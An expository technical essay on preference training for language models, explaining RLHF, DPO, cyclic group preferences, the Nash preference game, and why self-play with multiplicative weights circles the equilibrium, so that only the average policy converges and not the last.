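# Last-iterate and average-iterate convergence in preference optimisation for language models

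## Preference training and the preference game

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. People, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training then raises the probability of responses like the ones they picked. Developers use these methods late in training, when a model can already write fluent text, to make it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

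One branch of the theory treats this training as a game between two models, because a group's preferences can form a cycle. There may then be no best response, and the most one can aim for is a model that no rival beats. Algorithms for such games produce a series of models, one per training step. For many of them, the proofs cover only the average of the series, which is called average-iterate convergence. A guarantee that covers the final model, called last-iterate convergence, is more useful to developers, who normally deploy one model from the end of training and discard the rest.

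### From comparisons to a training objective

A language model takes a prompt x, made up of the user's request and any surrounding text, and writes a response y. The same prompt can lead to many different responses, so theorists describe the model as a policy, which assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible response. Training adjusts these probabilities, usually starting from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. That starting model also serves as the reference policy μ, and most methods penalise the new policy for moving far from it.

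Preference training starts with data on which responses people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early and influential example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, they hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The comparison dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the team considered high. That is probably right for such a subjective task, but the contractors still disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

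"Better" therefore has to be defined statistically. The preference function Pr(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′, given the prompt x. Pr(y ≻ y′ | x) and Pr(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one, and the probability is one half when a response is compared with itself.

Most training pipelines simplify this function with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a single score r(x, y), and that preference probabilities depend only on score differences:

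Pr(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))]

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of log 9, about 2.2, raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.9, or odds of nine to one. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption because it makes the odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B and B to C, each at nine to one, they must prefer A to C at 81 to one.

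Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on these scores. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, by making the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of the objective. The policy should maximise

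E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ μ)

where E averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(p ‖ μ) = Σ p(y) log[p(y) / μ(y)]

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. Take three possible responses, a policy that always gives the first, and a policy that picks among the three uniformly. The divergence of the first policy from the second is log 3, about 1.1, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the first policy gives two of the responses no probability at all. The order matters later, since convergence proofs use the same quantity as a distance to the equilibrium.

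Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can earn high scores for bad responses. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Under the best policy for the penalised objective, the probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability μ(y | x) times exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 1, a score lead of log 9 over another response multiplies the odds between the two by nine. With β = 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion, so the policy keeps very little of the reference policy's variety.

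Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the scores in terms of the policy. It then fits the policy directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference policy.

Both approaches are in current use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of post-training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, ends with RLHF against a learned reward model. Its developers put that stage last because long optimisation against a learned reward tends to exploit the reward's errors. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses an online form of DPO, in which the developers sample two responses from the current policy, rank them with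 a pairwise reward model, and train on the result. They report that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset did. This loop is already much like a game, since both competing responses come from the current policy.

### Consistent people, circular preferences

Everything so far assumes that a score exists. A group's preferences can violate this assumption even when each person's are consistent. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example with three people and three responses, A, B and C. The first person ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. The first and third people prefer A to B, the second and third prefer B to C, and the first and second prefer C to A. If one of the three is chosen at random to compare two responses, each of these preferences holds with probability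 2/3, and together they form a cycle.

No scores can reproduce this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another one doesn't help. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the majority's choice in each pair has the higher score, which is close to the minimum one can ask of a reward model. They prove that, ties aside, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

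If developers fit a reward model anyway, its scores depend on the policy that generated the data. Munos and colleagues show that this is because the best Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's average win rate against that policy. If half of the sampled responses are B, and A and C make up a quarter each, then A wins about 54% of the time against that mixture, B exactly half, and C about 46%, so the reward model scores A highest. If the sample had been heavy in C instead, the model would have scored B highest, even though people's preferences were the same.

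The frequency of cycles in practice is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle about 6% of the time. Cycles quickly become more likely with more responses. If at least three people each rank n responses uniformly at random, the probability that no cycle exists shrinks exponentially in n. The same is true in a model where some responses are more popular than others by a bounded factor. Real raters don't rank at random, especially not on prompts with one correct answer, so the theorem is better read as a warning about long lists of comparable responses than as an estimate of how often cycles occur.

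A cycle among some of the responses may also be harmless. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but people prefer a fourth to each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The fourth response is still an obvious target. Problems arise when no response beats all the others. Under the same random-ranking assumptions, this becomes the normal case as n grows, though slowly. With three raters, the probability that some response beats all the others falls roughly as one over the square root of n.

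### A game between policies

Munos and colleagues respond by dropping the scores and working with the preference function itself. Pr(p ≻ q) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from policy p to one from policy q, averaged over prompts. In the preference game, one player picks p and receives Pr(p ≻ q), while the other picks q and receives Pr(q ≻ p). The payoffs add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

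A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In the preference game, a policy p* is an equilibrium strategy if Pr(p* ≻ q) is at least one half for every rival policy q. We call such a policy an original equilibrium because the game carries no penalty for leaving the reference policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that one exists. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the idea comes from voting theory, where it is called a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. They add that when a reward function explains people's preferences, the equilibrium coincides with the best policy for that reward.

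When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium has to randomise. Munos and colleagues use a second population of three types of people to show the difference this makes. Each type has one firm preference between two of the three responses and is otherwise indifferent, and the firm preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a policy that simply maximises a fitted Bradley-Terry score gives the same response every time. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third, that policy switches entirely to a different response. The equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, which shift only slightly when the population does. A KL penalty would reduce this contrast, since the penalised optimum also varies smoothly with the scores, but it would pull the policy towards the reference policy rather than towards a fair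 split of the population.

A policy with a higher average score can lose to one with a lower average score even when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues construct three responses whose preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and then restrict the available policies to those that give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two responses gives an average score of about 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third. But people prefer the third response to the mixture with probability 50/99, just over half, because one very high score can raise an average without winning more comparisons. The restriction is artificial, though a KL penalty acts as a soft restriction on policies.

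In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interpret the equilibrium as "the aligned policy". This goes well beyond the mathematical result, which is only that no other policy beats it under these raters' preferences. Whether such a policy is the right target is open to dispute.

### Symmetry and the duality gap

The game becomes easier to handle in matrix form. Fix one prompt and list its possible responses. The margin matrix P has an entry for each pair, equal to the preference probability minus one half:

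P(a, b) = Pr(a ≻ b) − 1/2

A positive entry in row a and column b of P means people tend to prefer response a to response b. Swapping a and b flips the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. If policies p and q are written as lists of response probabilities, then pᵀPq is the margin by which p beats q. The value of pᵀPp is always zero because a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself.

The value of a game is the highest payoff that the first player can guarantee whatever the second player does. Here it is one half. If some policy guaranteed the first player more than that, the second player could pick the same policy and reduce the first player's payoff to exactly one half. So neither player can guarantee more than one half. By the minimax theorem, the two players' guarantees add up to one, so each must be one half.

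The same symmetry allows an equilibrium in which both players use one policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that if policies p and q form an equilibrium, then so do two copies of p and two copies of q. Each policy wins with probability at least one half against any opponent, so a player facing a copy of its own policy cannot gain by switching to another.

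Developers therefore need to train only one model. Swamy and colleagues prove this by following two learners step by step. If both start from the same policy and use the same update rule, symmetry means that they face the same losses at the first step, so their policies remain identical after that step and every later one. Training a policy on comparisons of its responses with each other or with those of its earlier versions is called self-play. It takes less memory than training two large models and avoids the well-known instability of training two networks against each other.

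What remains is a way to say how far a given policy is from an original equilibrium. Chen and colleagues use the duality gap. It adds up two quantities: the largest margin by which any opponent can beat p, and the largest margin by which p can lose to any opponent. In a symmetric game these are the same number, hence a factor of two. The best opponent also need not randomise, because its winning margin is a weighted average over its responses and no average exceeds its largest term. The gap is therefore

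gap(p) = 2 × (largest entry of Pp)

where the entry of Pp for response a is the margin by which "always answer a" beats p. If we weight these entries by p's own probabilities, they average to zero, so the largest can't be negative. It is zero exactly when no response beats p, that is, when p is an original equilibrium. At the other extreme, a gap of 1 means that some opponent wins every comparison. With a real language model nobody can list all the responses, so the exact gap is a tool for theory and for small experiments.

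### A three-response cycle

A small example makes all of this concrete, and it is enough to show most of the behaviour that matters for convergence. Take one prompt and three responses. People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. The margin matrix is

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

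Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a policy gives to responses A, B and C. The entries of Pp are then 0.4(b − c) for A, 0.4(c − a) for B and 0.4(a − b) for C. For the uniform policy, all three entries are zero, so its gap is zero and it is an original equilibrium. No entry can be positive at an original equilibrium, and the entries always add up to zero, so all of them must be zero. This requires a = b = c, so the uniform policy is the only original equilibrium.

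For the policy that always answers A, the entries are 0, −0.4 and 0.4, and the gap is 0.8. An opponent that always answers C wins 90% of the comparisons against it. If a policy instead answers A half of the time and splits the rest evenly, the same opponent wins only 60% of the comparisons, and the gap is 0.2.

The example uses 0.9 for legibility, but a population of consistent people could not produce a cycle this strong. Any single ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three links in the cycle, so the three probabilities can add up to no more than 2, and here they add up to 2.7. The earlier example, with 2/3 for each link, is the strongest cycle with equal probabilities that such a population can produce. Replacing 0.9 with 2/3 reduces the margins from 0.4 to 1/6 and the gap of "always answer A" from 0.8 to 1/3, but does not change the equilibrium.

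A fixed reward model scores every policy by the same measure throughout training. In self-play, the measure changes because each update to the policy also changes its opponent. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of update rules, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches an equilibrium of the original game. But when training stops, the developer has the last policy, which may not be near that equilibrium.

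## What it means for training to converge

A training run of T steps produces a list of policies, p₁ to p_T, and a convergence guarantee is a claim about some quantity computed from that list. Four kinds are common. In the preference game, all of them can use the duality gap:

| Guarantee | What must approach zero as T grows |
|---|---|
| Last-iterate | the gap of the final policy p_T |
| Average-iterate | the gap of the average policy, (p₁ + … + p_T)/T |
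| Random-iterate | the average of the T separate gaps |
| Best-iterate | the smallest of the T gaps |

Average-iterate and random-iterate guarantees are easy to confuse. The average policy gives each response its mean probability over the whole training run. Sampling from it is equivalent to picking a training step at random for each new response and sampling from that step's policy. A random-iterate guarantee instead applies to the policy from a single step, which is picked at random once and then kept. A rival policy can exploit the weaknesses of that fixed policy, but it can't be tailored to a policy that is redrawn for every response.

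In the three-response cycle, the average policy can converge while the last, random and best iterates never improve. Suppose each policy is the best reply to the one before it, so the run cycles through always A, always C and always B, in that order. The gap of the average policy never exceeds 0.8/T and is exactly zero after every third step, but each individual policy has a gap of 0.8. Practical algorithms change their policies more gradually than this.

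In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) rank three of the guarantees. Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence. Random-iterate convergence also implies average-iterate convergence, because the average policy's gap is never larger than the average of the individual policies' gaps. Neither average-iterate nor best-iterate convergence implies the other. A best-iterate guarantee is hard to use because someone has to find the good policy among the iterates without knowing the exact gaps.

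### Rates and measures of error

An asymptotic guarantee promises only that the error eventually vanishes. A finite-time rate bounds the error after each number of steps, which is what a developer with a limited budget needs. Setting all constants to one, the three most common rates require the following numbers of steps:

| Bound on the error | Steps to 0.1 | Steps to 0.01 | Steps to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
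| 0.9^T | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 1/T | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/√T | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first row shows linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. It is called linear because the error follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A linearly converging error eventually falls below one that shrinks as 1/T, but this can take many steps if the factor is close to 1. For example, an error of 0.999^T takes 4,603 steps to reach 0.01, compared with 100 steps for an error of 1/T.

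Constants can matter even more when they depend on the game. Cai, Farina and colleagues show that no single last-iterate rate for optimistic multiplicative weights covers the broad class of zero-sum games in which its last iterate is known to converge. The proof uses a family of games with two actions per player, indexed by a small number δ. In each game, the gap is still above a fixed constant at some step of order 1/δ or later, so for any planned training length, some game in the family has a gap that large at a later step. Random iterates do little better, since their error after T steps can't be guaranteed to fall faster than about 1/log T. With a constant of one, reaching an error of 0.01 would take e^100 steps. For two-action games whose equilibrium uses every action, the best iterate has a rate of T^(−1/6), which would take a trillion steps to reach 0.01 with the same constant. These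 are worst cases over games that lack the symmetry of a preference game, so they don't predict how preference training will behave. But they show that a proof of last-iterate convergence can give a developer almost no information about a run of practical length.

It also matters what the error measures. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* that a vanishing last-iterate gap means the policies approach the set of equilibria, but not necessarily any one equilibrium in it. For instance, if people are indifferent between the only two possible responses, every policy is an original equilibrium, and a policy could keep changing forever with a gap of zero. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, under which the policies must approach one particular equilibrium.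 They also describe the equilibrium as unique, which would make the two definitions equivalent, but ties like the one above are counterexamples to uniqueness. The weaker property is often enough for safety, since every equilibrium is equally unexploitable, but a developer who wants the model's behaviour to stop changing needs the stronger one.

Many proofs bound neither of these directly and instead bound KL(p* ‖ p_T), the KL divergence of the final policy from an equilibrium p*. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating this divergence to differences in probability, converts such a bound into one on the gap:

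gap(p_T) ≤ √(2 · KL(p* ‖ p_T))

A divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees only a gap of about 0.14. To guarantee a gap of 0.01 this way, the divergence must fall to 0.00005. If the divergence shrinks as 0.9^T, this takes 94 steps instead of 44, a modest increase. If it shrinks as 1/T, it takes 20,000 steps instead of 100. Two papers that both report a rate of 1/T may therefore give quite different guarantees, if one rate is for the divergence and the other is for the gap.

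### What regret controls

Most proofs of average-iterate convergence rest on regret. Imagine a learner that picks a policy at each step and then finds out what every policy would have earned at that step. Its regret is the total payoff of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, minus the learner's own total:

Regret(T) = max over p of Σ [u_t(p) − u_t(p_t)]

where u_t(p) is the payoff that policy p would have earned at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps. An algorithm is "no-regret" if Regret(T)/T goes to zero. Standard algorithms keep regret to the order of √T, so that regret per step falls as 1/√T.

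Consider first the minimisation of a convex function f, which is a bowl-shaped function with no separate valleys. The learner picks points x₁ to x_T, and its payoff is −f. The best fixed choice is a minimiser x*, so

Regret(T)/T = average of [f(x_t) − f(x*)]

The right-hand side is the mean error of the iterates. A regret bound therefore limits the expected error of an iterate drawn uniformly at random from the run. Errors can't be negative, so at most a tenth of the iterates can have more than ten times the mean error. The error of the average iterate is no more than the mean error, because f is convex.

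In self-play, the payoff at step t is the margin against the current policy, u_t(p) = pᵀPp_t. The learner's own payoff is p_tᵀPp_t, which is always zero in a symmetric game, so only the hindsight term remains. Writing p̄ for the average policy,

Regret(T)/T = max over p of pᵀPp̄ = gap(p̄)/2

So regret exactly determines the gap of the average policy, and the calculation does not involve the gaps of the individual policies. In the run that went from A to C to B, regret never exceeds 0.4 and returns to zero every third step, although no policy in the run is less exploitable than the first. Zhang (2026) notes in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* that, in no-regret learning generally, the average strategies converge while the strategies at individual rounds can remain exploitable.

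A learner's own payoff is more informative in minimisation than in self-play. In minimisation, f(x_t) directly measures the quality of x_t, so a low total loss means that most of the points were good. In self-play, "always answer A" and the uniform policy both win half of their comparisons with themselves, although the first has a gap of 0.8 and the second has none. A training curve of a policy's win rate against itself would therefore be flat, however the policy changed. Measuring exploitability requires the payoffs of the responses that the policy could have given instead, and the difficult part is finding the best of those.

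Dynamic regret, a stricter notion, would restore the guarantee for individual policies. It compares the learner with the best policy at each step, rather than with one fixed policy. As *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes, it is equivalent to the cumulative duality gap, and so it controls the random iterate. In minimisation the two regrets are the same, because x* is the best choice at every step. In self-play, however, the best reply changes whenever the policy does. In the A, C, B run, dynamic regret grows by 0.4 at every step, while ordinary regret stays bounded.

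Some algorithms avoid this by averaging internally. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general recipe for turning the average iterates of one algorithm into the last iterates of another. Zhang's algorithm builds on the same idea. It updates hidden learners and plays a weighted average of their strategies. These algorithms have last-iterate guarantees and are easy to implement when a policy is a short list of probabilities. For a language model, they still require a way to average policies, which is a separate problem.

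### The last iterate of stochastic gradient descent

The theory of ordinary training also focused mostly on averages for a long time, even though practitioners used the final model. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill using a noisy estimate of the slope. For convex functions with bounded slopes, the average iterate has an error of order 1/√T after T steps, and no slope-based method can improve on that order in the worst case.

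The last iterate can do worse than the average when the function has a kink. For example, subgradient descent on f(x) = |x|, started at 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, because the slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. The average of each consecutive pair of points is exactly zero, where f is smallest. This is a little like cycling in a game, except that smaller steps fix it.

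*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (Shamir and Zhang, 2012) gave the first finite-time bound for individual iterates in this setting. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the last iterate has an expected error of order log(T)/√T. Shamir and Zhang first bound the mean error over the whole run, then over shorter and shorter stretches at its end, until only the last iterate remains. The mean error can rise slightly each time the stretch shortens, and these rises add up to the log(T) factor.

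Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent*, proved that the logarithm is unavoidable with these step sizes, even when the slopes contain no noise. For each T, they construct a function of T variables whose value increases at each of the first T steps. Averaging only the last few points doesn't help much. The average has to cover a constant fraction of the run to remove the logarithm.

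A different step-size schedule does remove it. In *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal*, Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli (2019) keep the step size constant for the first half of training, halve it for the next quarter, halve it again for the next eighth, and so on. The large early steps bring the iterate close to the minimum, and the smaller later steps stop it from bouncing around. The last iterate then has an error of order 1/√T, but the schedule requires knowing T in advance. Jain and colleagues conjectured that no schedule could do as well without knowing T.

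Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved the conjecture in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. If training might stop at any moment, a large step is risky, because it could be the last one. But if all the steps are small, the iterate may not get far enough from its starting point. The best possible compromise has an error of order √(log(T)/T). This is a smaller penalty than the full factor of log T that Jain and colleagues had guessed.

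Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, worked out how large the logarithmic factor is, constants included, when there is no noise. With the best constant step size, the last iterate's worst-case error after N steps is at most √(1 + log(N)/4) times the optimal bound. This factor is about 1.8 at ten thousand steps and 2.1 at a million, which I would call a small loss, at least when there is no noise. They also give a schedule that matches the optimal bound exactly, again for a value of N fixed beforehand.

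Beretta, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method*, study the effect of noise for functions of a single variable and constant steps of order 1/√T. If the noise has the same distribution at every step and every point, the logarithmic factor in the last iterate's error bound disappears. If the noise only has bounded variance, the factor can remain, because the iterate has too little time to recover from rare large shocks near the end of training.

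Language-model developers already use step-size schedules that help the last iterate. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites results showing that linearly declining step sizes are optimal for the last iterate in convex problems, and that language models respond to them much as the convex theory predicts, although their training isn't convex. Developers can instead average the model's weights over the run. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes averaging as typically less effective than decay, while *The Cost of an Unknown Horizon for the Last Iterate* (2026) cites pretraining experiments in which the two performed about equally well.

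None of this carries over to self-play, even with the same update rule. *Revisiting the Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Liu and Zhou, 2023) proves last-iterate rates for mirror descent, a family that includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights, which multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its current payoff, therefore has a last-iterate guarantee against a fixed opponent. But when it plays a copy of itself in the three-response cycle, it moves away from the equilibrium at any step size.

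## Why plain self-play circles the equilibrium

Multiplicative weights computes a payoff for every response and shifts probability towards the responses with higher payoffs. If p is the current policy, the next policy p′ is

p′(y) = p(y) · exp(η u(y)) / Z

where u(y) is the margin by which "always answer y" beats p, and η is the step size. Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(η u(y)) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Many papers use the probability of beating p instead of the margin. That adds one half to every payoff, which multiplies every term by the same factor and leaves p′ unchanged.

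The same p′ also solves an optimisation problem. Among all policies q, it maximises

η · qᵀPp − KL(q ‖ p)

Up to a constant factor, this is the penalised RLHF objective with the margin over p as the reward, p as the reference policy, and β equal to 1/η. Mirror descent is the general method of trading payoff against distance from the current policy. If half the squared Euclidean distance replaces the KL divergence, mirror descent becomes ordinary gradient ascent, with each step projected back onto the set of valid probability distributions.

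### One step on the three-response cycle

Take the cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. Start from a policy that answers A half of the time and use a step size of 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Payoff u | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Multiplier exp(u) | 1 | 0.905 | 1.105 |
| Probability × multiplier | 0.5 | 0.2262 | 0.2763 |
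| New probability | 0.499 | 0.226 | 0.276 |

The fourth row adds up to Z = 1.0025, so the final rescaling is slight.

The policy gives A too much probability, but the update hardly changes A's probability. A beats B as strongly as it loses to C, and the policy gives B and C equally often, so A's payoff is zero. The update moves probability from B to C, because C beats the overused A. This moves the policy around the equilibrium and slightly farther from it. KL(p* ‖ p), the policy's distance from the uniform equilibrium p*, rises from 0.0566 to 0.0591, and its duality gap rises from 0.2 to about 0.218.

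### Why every step moves outwards

The outward movement is not an accident of the starting point. Taking logarithms of the update formula gives log[p(y)/p′(y)] = log Z − η u(y). Averaging this over the responses of an original equilibrium p* gives

KL(p* ‖ p′) − KL(p* ‖ p) = log Z − η · p*ᵀPp

Suppose that p* gives every response positive probability. No entry of Pp* can be positive, and the entries average to zero when weighted by p*, so they must all be zero. Then p*ᵀPp, which equals −pᵀPp*, is zero too, and the change in the divergence is just

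log Z = log Σ p(y) · exp(η u(y))

This is log Z, where Z is the mean of exp(η u) under the current policy. By Jensen's inequality, Z is at least the exponential of the mean of η u. That mean is zero because a policy ties with itself, so Z is at least 1 and the divergence cannot fall. If p also gives every response positive probability, the divergence stays the same only when all the payoffs are equal, which happens only when p is already an equilibrium. In the worked example, the entire rise is log 1.0025 ≈ 0.0025.

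For small steps, log Z is about η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs, while the sideways movement is proportional to η. Smaller steps therefore make the policy drift outwards more slowly as it circles, but they never turn it inwards. Close to the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, a linear approximation to the update gives these figures:

| Step size | Steps per loop | Growth in KL divergence per loop |
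|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | × 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 272 | × 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 2,721 | × 1.015 |

In an evenly balanced cycle, a population of people with individually consistent preferences can produce margins of at most 1/6. With margins of that size and a step size of 1, a loop takes about 65 steps. A short training run might therefore cover only a small part of a loop, and a developer could mistake the movement for steady progress.

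Changing the step size during training doesn't help, because the divergence can't fall at any step under any schedule. So the final policy is never closer to the equilibrium, in this measure, than the initial policy.

Ordinary gradient steps have the same problem. In the three-response cycle, a gradient step of size η adds η² times the sum of the squared payoffs to the squared Euclidean distance from the equilibrium, as long as every probability stays positive. The distance grows because the payoff vector is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current policy, so a straight step along it lands further out.

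With a fixed step size, multiplicative weights drifts to the edge of the probability simplex in the three-response cycle. While the divergence is below any given bound, the policies stay in a region that excludes both the equilibrium and the edge, and each step there adds at least some fixed amount to the divergence. The divergence therefore grows without limit, so the smallest of the three probabilities approaches zero.

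Similar results hold well beyond this example. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that multiplicative weights approaches the boundary of the strategy space in zero-sum games and fluctuates erratically near it, even when the equilibrium uses every action. One of the paper's theorems on this behaviour excludes rock-paper-scissors, which has the same structure as the three-response cycle, but the argument above covers that case. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that a variant with random updates also moves away from the equilibria in expectation. In that variant, at least one player almost always gives some action a probability close to zero.

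### Closed orbits in continuous time

If the step size η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the policy follows a smooth path given by the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which each probability p(y) changes at the rate p(y) · u(y). The outward drift per step is proportional to η², so the total drift vanishes in this limit and KL(p* ‖ p) stays constant.

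In the three-response cycle, this divergence depends only on the product of the three probabilities. A policy that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) therefore moves along the closed curve where the product is 1/32. The curve doesn't pass through the equilibrium, so the policy circles forever. Its gap varies between about 0.105 and 0.217, so stopping at the right moment could halve the gap but not bring it close to zero.

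*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a more general result for two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Each player follows the regularised leader, meaning that at every moment it plays the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty on extreme strategies. With an entropy penalty, this is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

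The proof works with differences between the total payoffs of actions rather than with probabilities. In those coordinates, the motion preserves volume, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity, which plays the role of the KL divergence, keeps each path within a bounded region. Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning to its starting region. The proof holds for a broad class of penalties, including squared Euclidean distance, and the two players may use different ones.

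The theorem holds for almost every pair of starting strategies, but a model that plays itself starts from an identical pair. Identical pairs are a negligible fraction of all pairs, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee anything about self-play. For the three-response cycle, the closed curve shows directly that self-play circles the equilibrium.

Play keeps cycling even though, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues show, each player's average regret falls as fast as 1/t in continuous time.

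### The average-iterate bound

The calculation that proves the drift also proves that the average policy converges. The formula for the change in divergence holds for any comparison policy q in place of p*:

KL(q ‖ p′) − KL(q ‖ p) = log Z − η · qᵀPp

Add this up over T steps. On the left, every divergence cancels except the first and the last, and the last can't be negative. Rearranging gives

η Σ qᵀPp_t ≤ KL(q ‖ p₁) + Σ log Z_t

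The left-hand side is ηT times the margin by which q beats the average policy. The first term on the right reflects how unlikely q's responses were at the start, and the second is the accumulated drift. If no preference margin exceeds L, each log Z_t is at most η²L²/2 by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on means of exponentials.

The best opponent of the average policy can always give a single response. If training starts from a uniform policy over n responses, KL(q ‖ p₁) is then log n. Dividing by ηT and doubling gives

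gap(average policy) ≤ 2 log(n)/(ηT) + ηL²

Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second. The best compromise is η = √(2 log(n)/T)/L, which gives

gap(average policy) ≤ 2L · √(2 log(n)/T)

With L = 0.4, three responses and 10,000 steps, the step size is about 0.037 and the bound is about 0.012. The uniform policy is the equilibrium of this game, so a fairer test starts from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This changes log 3 to log 4 in the bound, which rises to about 0.013. Yet all 10,000 individual policies have gaps of at least 0.105, because none is closer to the equilibrium than the first, and every policy at least that far away has a gap at least that large.

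For a language model, the bound is much weaker because it depends on log(1/p₁(y)), where y is the opponent's best response, and the starting model p₁ gives most responses a tiny probability. If y starts with probability e^(−100), which is plausible for a paragraph of text, and margins can be as large as one half, the bound is √(200/T). This is uninformative for the first 200 steps, since no gap can exceed 1, and it reaches 0.1 only after 20,000 steps. Actual training may do better than this worst case.

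### What SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization prove

Several algorithms for preference training build on this argument, including Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) by Swamy and colleagues. They prove a general theorem about the average policy and derive a rate for multiplicative weights. If a response consists of H successive decisions with n options each, the average policy's gap is at most 4H · √(log(n)/T), after converting from their payoff scale of −1 to 1. Treating a whole response as one decision sets H to 1. The basic theorem assumes that the learner observes the payoff of every policy at each step, but an extension allows sampled comparisons.

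The theoretical version of SPO returns the average of all its policies, while the practical version returns the single policy that performs best on validation data. The theorem doesn't cover that policy. Swamy and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots suggest that this gap matters. In a task with circular preferences over directions, the robot kept sweeping out full circles during training. They note that an optimistic update could give last-iterate convergence, and they leave last-iterate behaviour under limited feedback as an open problem.

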